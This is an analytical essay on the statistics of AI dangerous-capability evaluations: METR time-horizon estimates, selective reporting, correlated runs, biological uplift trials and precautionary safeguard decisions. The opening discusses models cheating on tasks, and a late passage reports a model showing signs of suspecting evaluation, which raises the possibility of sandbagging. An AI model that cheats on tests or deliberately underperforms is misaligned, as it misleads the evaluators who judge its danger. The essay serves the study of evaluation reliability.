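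Each way of handling the runs in which the model cheated makes an assumption about what it would have done otherwise. Counting them as failures assumes that it could not have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them assumes that the remaining runs are a fair sample, but they were not, because the discarded runs included all the data for several informative long tasks.

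In the previous section's running example, a dangerous model succeeds in half of its attempts and a safe one in a fifth. Suppose ten attempts produce three honest successes, four honest failures and three cheating runs. If the cheating runs count as failures, the likelihood ratio is 0.58, which favours safety. If the evaluator discards them, it is 2.4, and if they count as successes, it is 37. It is better to treat cheating as a third outcome and estimate how often dangerous and safe models would each cheat. Discarding the runs is correct only if the two kinds of model cheat equally often and the honest runs still have the original success rates. Whether those conditions hold depends on the threshold. Extracting hidden source code takes skill, so for a threshold on hacking the cheating might itself be evidence of danger.

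METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It regards its current suite as unreliable above 16 hours, and two of the figures are far above that. The third is below 16 hours, but its interval extends to 40 hours.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In Bayesian terms, the horizon test barely changed the odds, so the posterior stayed close to the probability based on the other evidence. This is a legitimate way to support a below-threshold claim, but the claim is then only as reliable as the other evidence, which includes benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI itself.

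### How few long tasks there are

A test can separate models near a threshold only if it has enough tasks of about the right difficulty. METR (2026), which introduced the current suite in January, reported that 31 of its 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Suitable tasks were also scarce in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons at the time. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers behind the original horizon study said that the team had made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars.

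With so few tasks, changing the suite changes the results. The January version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most such changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. If a developer had set a hypothetical danger threshold of 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have crossed it without any change in the model. Both intervals, 68 to 281 minutes on the old suite and 117 to 480 on the new one, include that threshold, so the result would have been borderline each time. METR acknowledges that it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

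The curve-fitting can also be wrong. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a penalty on the squared slope (β²) that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The error affected strong models most because no long tasks constrained the far end of their curves.

In a note on the correction, METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would have changed the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the list, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Using only the private tasks reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it excluded five public machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well, which shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. METR found no sign that the model had memorised these tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

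METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This raised the model's score but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on these very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it fell to 50 percent success at a longer task length. A longer horizon therefore doesn't always mean that the model did better on long tasks.

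The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to have been overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky. Allowing for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, but METR is very unsure of the figure. Most of the alternative analyses METR tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons but left them inside the published intervals, which often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. An evaluator who used the whole interval from the start would have had little to revise in March.

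The kind of task matters as well as the number of tasks. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects for clear-cut problems and leaves out the messiness of real work. METR partly agrees, having found that models did worse on messier tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer capability tests. These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A suite of checkable tasks may therefore overstate the danger for a threshold about automating research. This is less of a concern for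 a threshold about breaking into computers, where success is usually easy to verify.

### Choosing a result from several batteries

The effect of test selection can be calculated exactly in the running example, where a battery is a set of ten attempts and the developer treats four or more successes as alarming. One kind of report describes a single battery, while another gives only the fact that at least one of five batteries had a particular result. The figures assume that the five batteries are independent given the model's true success rate.

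| What the evaluator learns | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Danger, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One battery had four or more successes | 83% | 12% | 6.85 | 43% |
| At least one of five had four or more | over 99.9% | 47% | 2.1 | 19% |
| One battery had three or fewer | 17% | 88% | 0.20 | 2% |
| At least one of five had three or fewer | 61% | over 99.9% | 0.61 | 6% |

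Nearly half of safe models reach four successes at least once in five batteries, so learning that a model did so is weak evidence of danger. A dangerous model also has a 61 percent chance of producing at least one reassuring score in five batteries. Developers who quote only that score, as if they had run only one battery, make the evidence for safety look three times as strong as it is.

The 6.85 in the first row is larger than the 2.3 that the previous section gave for exactly four successes because "four or more" includes scores of five, six and above, which dangerous models reach far more often than safe ones. An evaluator who knows the exact score should use it. If the five batteries share tasks or faults, they provide fewer than five separate chances. Five identical batteries count as one, and the ratios return to 6.85 and 0.20.

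An evaluator who has all five scores does not need the table. Suppose the scores are 3, 5, 6, 4 and 5. Together they make 23 successes in 50 attempts, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4,400 in favour of danger, although the 3 alone would have favoured safety.

### The best of several attempts

A developer can also select within a task, by letting the model try several times and recording a success if any attempt works. This may be the right measure for a danger threshold, since a real attacker can often retry, but it makes a success weaker evidence of danger and a failure much stronger evidence of safety than they would be with a single attempt. In the running example, with five independent attempts at each task, a dangerous model solves 97 percent of tasks and a safe one 67 percent. Each solved task then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.4, compared with 2.5 for a single attempt,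 and each unsolved task multiplies them by 0.095, compared with 0.625.

An evaluator therefore can't compare a best-of-five score directly with a single-attempt success rate. If the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, a best-of-five score of 40 percent corresponds to a single-attempt rate of about 10 percent. Comparing the 40 percent with a threshold set for single attempts would make the model look about four times as reliable as it is.

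Real attempts are far from independent. METR examined GPT-5 on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon at the time. The model always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate is 50 percent with one attempt and only 66 percent with five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts would raise the rate to 97 percent.

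### How much correlated runs are worth

The same pattern limits how much an evaluator can learn by repeating runs. For n runs in groups of m, where two runs in the same group have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation gives the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the GPT-5 pattern, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about two thirds. METR makes six runs of each task, so the formula gives 6 / (1 + 5 × 2/3), or about 1.4 independent runs per task. Sixty runs on ten such tasks therefore measure the model's average success rate about as precisely as 14 runs on 14 different tasks.

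The difference can greatly change an evaluator's update. In the running example, 24 successes in 60 independent runs would give a likelihood ratio of about 160. Scaling the evidence down to 14 effective runs, which is only a rough correction, gives a ratio of about 3. An evaluator who began with a 10 percent probability of danger would then end at 26 percent instead of 95 percent.

Results on different tasks can also be correlated, because a model that knows one technique may solve every task that needs it. METR's suite has about 80 families, each with up to 20 similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. Sampling individual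 runs as though they were unrelated would make the interval too narrow, and a borderline result might look decisive.

### Stopping when the answer is welcome

Suppose a developer checks the results after each attempt and stops as soon as they favour safety (a likelihood ratio below 1). Every safe model in the running example eventually reaches that point, and about 69 percent of dangerous ones do too, most of them by failing the first attempt. If the developer reports only that the evidence favoured safety when testing ended, that report has a likelihood ratio of 0.69.

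An evaluator who sees every attempt is in a better position. The record will usually contain a single failure, with a ratio of 0.625, or a slightly longer run with a ratio close to 1. These ratios are correct whatever the developer's motive for stopping, as long as the decision to stop depended only on the recorded results, because the probability of the observed sequence is then the same whether or not the developer planned to stop there. Requiring the ratio to fall to 1/19 gives further protection, because at most one dangerous model in 19 will ever reach that limit, however long the developer keeps testing.

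Classical tests lack this protection unless their design allows for repeated looks. A test with a 5 percent error rate at a fixed sample size has a higher error rate if the tester checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result. Omitting some of the failed or unwelcome attempts from the published results is worse, because then neither method works.

### Adding harder tests after an alarming score

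An alarming result is a good reason to run more tests, but pooling the new results with the old can distort the evidence. Suppose a model has succeeded in four of ten attempts, and the developer adds ten tasks so hard that neither a dangerous model nor a safe one could solve any of them. The model fails them all. These failures provide no evidence either way, so the likelihood ratio should stay at 2.3, which is mild evidence of danger. But if the developer treats the combined score of four in twenty as twenty attempts at the original difficulty, the ratio falls to 0.02, which would be strong evidence of safety.

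Scoring each battery against its own expected success rates solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the developer investigates only the alarming scores. In the running example, a dangerous model has a 17 percent chance of scoring three or fewer and escaping notice. If a score of four or more leads to a follow-up test that wrongly clears 30 percent of the dangerous models it is given, and the developer accepts that result as final, the total chance of escaping notice rises to 42 percent. The follow-up also clears some false alarms, as intended, but the developer does no similar check for dangerous models among the low scores.

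The 2024 preprint *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* lists motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. Developers facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then put their remaining effort into tests that justify the dismissal. If the threshold is still some way off, the preprint recommends registering new tests before running them, along with the results expected if the current danger estimate is accurate and those expected if it is biased.

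### When tests miss high capability

The preprint's main contribution is a model of tests that become less sensitive at higher levels of danger. The model places danger on a single scale. At each level u, the tests have a detection rate r(u), so they have probability r(u)du of revealing a capability that the AI system has within a small step of width du. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected a capability.

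Take a system whose true level y is above the threshold y*. The tests miss the crossing only if they detect nothing anywhere between the two. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all the small steps gives

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

Suppose the threshold is at level 5 and the system has reached level 10. If the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, there is an 8 percent chance of missing the crossing. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to 41 percent. It is higher still if the threshold itself is in the poorly tested range, and exceeds 80 percent in one of the preprint's scenarios.

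The estimate is also too low on average. The model assumes that tests never produce false positives, so the highest detected level can fall short of the true level but cannot exceed it. With a constant detection rate k, the average shortfall settles at about 1/k, or two levels for a rate of 0.5. The shortfall grows once systems move into a range with weaker tests. An evaluator who watches only the estimates may then wrongly conclude that progress towards danger has slowed, because the tests detect less of it.

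The assumption about false positives limits how far this applies. When scoring errors or leaked answers can produce a false success, taking the highest result from many tests pushes the estimate up, as it did with five batteries. METR's horizon also comes from a fitted curve, so unlike a record of the longest task a model has passed, it can exceed the longest task in the suite. This is how GPT-5.6 Sol could score over 270 hours on a suite with no task above 30 hours. The downward bias is therefore a reason for caution about claims based on the hardest task a model has been seen to complete, but not a general reason to raise every published horizon. According to the preprint, its assumptions are also unlikely to hold exactly, and real detection rates are hard to infer from published evaluations.

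### Known rules and hidden ones

Selection does little harm if the evaluator knows the selection rule and can include it in the calculation. Suppose a developer runs five batteries and reports only the lowest score, three out of ten. Read as a single battery, this gives a ratio of 0.58, which favours safety. But the other four batteries must each have had at least three successes, which is very unlikely for a safe model, so the correct ratio is 106, which favours danger. If the developer instead reports only the highest of the five scores, and it is four out of ten, the ratio is 0.023. This favours safety, because a dangerous model would almost certainly have scored higher at least once.

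If the rule is hidden, the evaluator has to guess whether a report of three out of ten describes the only battery or the lowest of five. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it was the lowest of five, the two possibilities roughly cancel out and the report is neutral. A lower chance makes the report evidence of safety, and a higher one makes it evidence of danger. The evaluator needs to know how many batteries there were, which a more precise score would not reveal.

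Suppose everyone knows that a developer ran exactly one battery and would publish a score of three or fewer but withhold anything higher. A published low score is as strong as evidence as it would be without this policy, because the policy doesn't change how often either kind of model scores that low. If the developer publishes nothing, outsiders can infer that the model scored four or more, which has a ratio of 6.85. They can't infer this if they don't know that the test took place.

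METR disclosed its scoring rule for GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results under two alternatives, so readers who disagree with the standard rule can use another. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, which was meant to check for confidential material. But readers can't tell whether a harsher assessment would have been published.

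Gaps in METR's public chart are harder to interpret. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. After the update of 8 May 2026, the chart lacked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. A model may be missing because METR had no time to test it, but METR is also less likely to get a reliable estimate for a model that cheats a lot or can do nearly everything in the suite. The chart is therefore weak evidence that every current model falls below a given horizon.

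## Biological weapons: from "below the threshold" to "cannot rule it out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was far enough below a biological threshold. It had made that claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent. Neither company concluded that its model had crossed the threshold.

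### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a claim and a warning

Anthropic's threshold, like the later CB-1, concerned significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. To measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of the model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

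Outside participants averaged 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27 and 57 percent. The company put the uplift at about 2.1 times. Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Even with the model, nobody wrote a convincing plan free of critical failures.

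Other tests were less reassuring. The model scored 69.7 percent on a long virology task. Anthropic would have taken a score below 50 percent as ruling out danger and one above 80 percent as a sign of it, so the result was inconclusive. The model also exceeded the human baseline on a set of virology questions. Anthropic still judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but warned of a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

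After that release, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It would therefore have given Claude Opus 4 the same designation after a wide range of test results, so outsiders could learn little about the model from the designation alone and had to look at the scores.

### Claude Opus 4: inside the cut-off, but not ruled out

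For the new models, Anthropic repeated the planning trial with groups of eight to ten people.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 is on the acceptable side of 2.8, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

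The arithmetic supports that caution, because uplift is one average divided by another and the divisor here is small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6. On those assumptions, an evaluator with a flat prior would see about a 30 percent chance that the true uplift is above 2.8. These estimates account only for chance differences between participants, not for the gap between a written plan and laboratory work, which a 2026 trial with novices examined directly.

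The grading also affected the results. When Deloitte applied an updated rubric to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trial, that model's uplift fell from 2.1 to 1.53, which strengthened the older claim even though the model had not changed. If the old rubric had inflated Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the figure would have been about 3.5, well over the cut-off.

At the other end, the trial could not have reached the 5 times that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. With the control group at 25 percent, perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given an uplift of only 4. (Anthropic also listed an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

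Opus 4's other results were mixed. On two virology tasks it scored 83 and 72 percent, the first above the 80 percent mark. Both scores are the best of five attempts, so they are weaker evidence of danger than single-attempt scores. On questions about biological weapons it beat experts on 17 of 33, far short of Anthropic's cut-off of 27 and one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk in some of the steps toward a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

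Anthropic concluded that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4". It called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action" and said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

This kind of conclusion was likely because most of the tests were rule-out tests. Anthropic also describes "rule-in" tests, which aim to show that a model has crossed a threshold. These are much harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

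Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the lighter safeguards. Its virology scores of 55 and 63.5 percent were also in the inconclusive range, and its planning trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold therefore depended on weighing all the tests together.

### ChatGPT agent: small gains from a high starting point

In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm.

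On most of OpenAI's own tests, the agent was little better than its predecessors. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, also found that the agent performed similarly to earlier OpenAI models like o3. The agent did no better than older models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. It achieved the highest score yet on 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but remained below 42 percent, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 scored 43 percent on this test, but lowered the figure below the scientists' median after further work to remove contamination, meaning cases where a model could find the answers instead of working them out.

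SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a clearer gain. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer system. A system no better than o3 would answer four or more correctly about one time in twenty.

The agent scored below o3 on two other question sets, but during testing it had apparently begun to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. Those low scores are therefore weak evidence of what it could do.

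OpenAI described its previous models as already "on the cusp" of High and argued that improvements that look minor individually can together push a model over the threshold, so its case for acting did not depend on any single test. A month later, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary designation in almost the same words.

### When a small probability is enough

A developer can act on a small probability of danger if missing the danger would cost far more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold. Let F be the cost of putting safeguards on a model that does not need them, and M the cost of releasing a dangerous model without them. If safeguards prevent the harm completely, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

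p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worth having once the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. In the running example of a hacking test, the evaluator began with a 10 percent probability of danger, so the safeguards were already worth having before the model succeeded in four of ten attempts and the probability rose to 21 percent.

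| Cost of a missed danger, in false alarms | Cut-off | Scores out of ten that justify safeguards, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 or more |
| 10 | 9% | 4 or more |
| 100 | 1% | 2 or more |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | any score, even 0 |

At a cost ratio of 100, the evaluator should lift the safeguards only if the model scores zero or one. A safe model scores that low only 38 percent of the time, so most safe models would keep safeguards they don't need. At a ratio of 1,000, no score on ten attempts would justify lifting them, so the evaluator needs a longer test. Anthropic's decision to prepare safeguards before it had Opus 4's results fits this reasoning, though the company published no cost ratio.

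Nobody can measure M well, because it is an expected harm that depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed, and how much damage they could do.

Safeguards also don't prevent all the harm. If they prevent half of it, the cut-off at a ratio of 100 doubles to about 2 percent. Anthropic's main biological safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic first deployed them in May 2025, but they did not cover contractor chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company's rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons rose after the disclosure, but only to "low".

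False alarms also do harm, because classifiers block legitimate researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model so that it blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If blocked requests were the only harm from a false alarm and protection stayed as strong, this reduction would lower the cut-off from 1 percent to about 0.15 percent. More precise safeguards therefore justify acting on weaker evidence.

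The rule does not specify whose losses to count. A developer loses customers after a false alarm, but the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high.

### Guard bands and safety buffers

Engineers who inspect manufactured parts face the same problem when a measurement falls close to a limit. The standard international guide, JCGM 106 (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2012), addresses it with guard bands, which are gaps between the legal or contractual limit and the limit the inspector applies.

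Suppose a part must weigh no more than 100 grams and the scale has a standard uncertainty of 1 gram. If the inspector knows little about the part beforehand, a reading of exactly 100 grams means an even chance that it is too heavy. Accepting only readings up to 98 grams keeps that chance to at most about 2.3 percent. If accepting an overweight part is 100 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the limit should be about 97.7 grams, where the chance is about 1 percent. This approach, called guarded acceptance, protects the buyer but makes the producer scrap more good parts.

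Guarded rejection moves the limit the other way, so that the inspector rejects a part only if it weighs more than, say, 102 grams. It suits cases where the accuser bears the burden of proof, such as speeding fines. A developer using guarded rejection would add safeguards only after "definitive evidence" of danger, which OpenAI declined to wait for.

If the ± figures are again standard deviations for groups of nine, a guard band for the planning trial would cap the measured uplift at about 1.8, which leaves a 1 percent chance that the true uplift is above 2.8. Opus 4 fails at 2.53 and Sonnet 4 passes at 1.70, which matches Anthropic's two decisions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes at its regraded 1.53 but would have failed at its original 2.1. If the ± figures are instead 95 percent intervals, the limit drops to about 1.4 and Sonnet 4 fails too, so the match no longer holds.

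Anthropic's requirement that a model be "sufficiently far below" a threshold worked like guarded acceptance, but without a stated width for the guard band. A metrologist calculates that width from a known uncertainty and a chosen risk. An AI developer's buffer must cover measurement error, the gap between a proxy task and a real attack, and prompts and tools that people invent after the release. No formula turns the last two into a number, but a developer could still publish its margin and the reasons for it.

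### Separating the belief from the decision

Critics can object that a precautionary designation hides what the evaluator believes. With a cut-off of 1 percent, a developer would give the same label to a model with a 2 percent chance of being dangerous and to one with a 95 percent chance. Readers who take the label as a finding that the model is dangerous will overestimate the danger. If they later learn that such labels are routine, they may ignore one that reflects strong evidence.

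A developer can avoid this by publishing what it believes about the risk alongside its decision, and OpenAI's staff partly did so. Fortune (2025) quoted one of them as saying that the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". Keren Gu, a safety researcher there, also distinguished the missing evidence from the decision to act. Anthropic published its trial scores and cut-offs, which let outsiders make their own estimates.

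However, neither company gave a probability for its designation. "No definitive evidence" could mean a 5 percent or an 80 percent chance of danger. Anthropic wrote that its best estimates of how trial results translate into real uplift came from a probabilistic model, so it had at least some of the numbers a reader would want. It keeps some biological thresholds and results private for security reasons, but an overall probability would reveal little about how to make a weapon. The objection therefore supports fuller reporting, but it is a weak reason to delay the safeguards.

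### CB-2: what one model can inherit from another

By mid-2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but it was less clear whether they had CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true because CB-2, as reworded in May, requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists, and a model can make a team of specialists much more effective without being able to replace them.

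For several other models, Anthropic argued by comparison. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. In July, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

The logic is sound if the new model is no better than the old one at anything that matters for the threshold when testers work equally hard to draw out both models' abilities. The new model then cannot be more likely to be dangerous than the old one. Being "no more capable overall" is a weaker condition, because a model can be worse on average but better at the one skill an attacker lacks. Anthropic came closer to the strict condition with Claude Sonnet 5, which scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research ability, though that comparison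 concerned a different threshold.

Claude Mythos 5.1 could not inherit its status in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 1 September, presented it as an advance on the frontier, with better scientific reasoning, so the company needed new evidence that it was below CB-2. MCNAIR reviewed the public part of that evidence and noted that it depended on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was introduced on 28 May, before Mythos 5 was released.

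Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model gives two reasons for placing it below CB-2. It differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the earlier model.

The second reason is stronger. If CB-2 requires a certain skill and testers show that Opus 5.5 still lacks it, the claim holds regardless of the model's other scores. The claim fails if an attacker can make up for the weakness with a software tool or another model, or if the skill was not essential. It is also unclear from "several" whether Opus 5.5 had overcome other weaknesses. A list of the disqualifying weaknesses, with the result for each new model, would let readers see how many remained.

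Similarity to Mythos 5.1 gives less support. The claim about Opus 5.5 then has all the uncertainty of the older claim, plus whatever the "modest" differences between the models might add. Similarity is also not independent confirmation, because if a faulty test led Anthropic to misjudge Mythos 5.1, the same fault probably affects the assessment of Opus 5.5.

### How modest differences add up

If testers compare each new model only with the one before, they can miss a series of small gains that together cross a threshold. Suppose they give each model 100 independent tasks, and success rates are near one half. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a gain of 4 points looks like noise. Five such gains add up to 20 points, which is almost three standard errors and easy to see when testers compare the latest model with the first.

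The same thing can happen to probabilities. If the first model has a 5 percent chance of being over the threshold, and each of the next five has a 3 percent chance of crossing it if its predecessor had not, the sixth model's chance is 18 percent, even though no single release added more than 3 points.

Anthropic recognised this danger in 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 on unusual biology questions that served as a weak proxy for designing new threats. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference well within the error. Anthropic counted this as weak evidence against a large increase in ability, but not as a strong reason to rule out the higher threshold, because gradual changes can hide the crossing of a threshold. It called this a "frog-boiling effect". SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 0.10. Both models scored far above that,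 so their similar scores did not show how close either was to the threshold.

Comparisons also assume that both models perform to the best of their ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, during testing, suspicion of being evaluated appeared in their outputs more often than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It could also affect inherited claims about CB-2, because if Mythos 5.2 shows the same weaknesses as Mythos 5.1, testers need to rule out sandbagging before they conclude that it still lacks the skills.

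## Two studies of biological risk: a trial with no clear effect and forecasts tied to a test result

The planning trials behind the 2025 designations measured how good a plan people could write, but didn't test whether the same people could do the laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between novices with AI models and novices with only the internet. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, so the result bears directly on a model that Anthropic had been unable to show was below the danger threshold.

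The same year, a group of experts estimated how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if models matched top virologists on a written test. Models turned out to have done so already. The two studies addressed different questions, although their results seem to conflict.

### A trial in a working laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list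 that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The primary endpoint, the main outcome the team chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The risk ratio below is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
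|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear gain, and the model group also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant, with 79.7 percent of the model group succeeding and 62.5 percent of the other group. But the team tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Even if the models had no effect, four independent tests would produce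 at least one significant result about 19 percent of the time.

The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was also ahead at 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who fails an early step usually misses the later ones too.

### What nine successes can show

A finding of "no significant difference" would be unsurprising if models had no effect, but it might be almost as unsurprising if they had a moderate one. The team had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks, which would have given the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only nine people finished, four with models and five without. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting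 a tripling.

A likelihood ratio shows how much those nine people can tell us. Suppose for simplicity that the groups were the same size. If models have no effect, each finisher is equally likely to come from either group. If models double the success rate, each finisher has a two-in-three chance of coming from the model group. The ratio for a doubling against no effect is then roughly

(0.667 / 0.5)⁴ × (0.333 / 0.5)⁵ = 0.42

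An evaluator who considered the two equally likely beforehand would lower the probability of a doubling from 50 to 29 percent. For a tripling the ratio is 0.16, and for a fivefold increase it is 0.03. The primary endpoint result is therefore strong evidence against a very large uplift but weak evidence against a moderate one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports "some confidence there was not a large effect".

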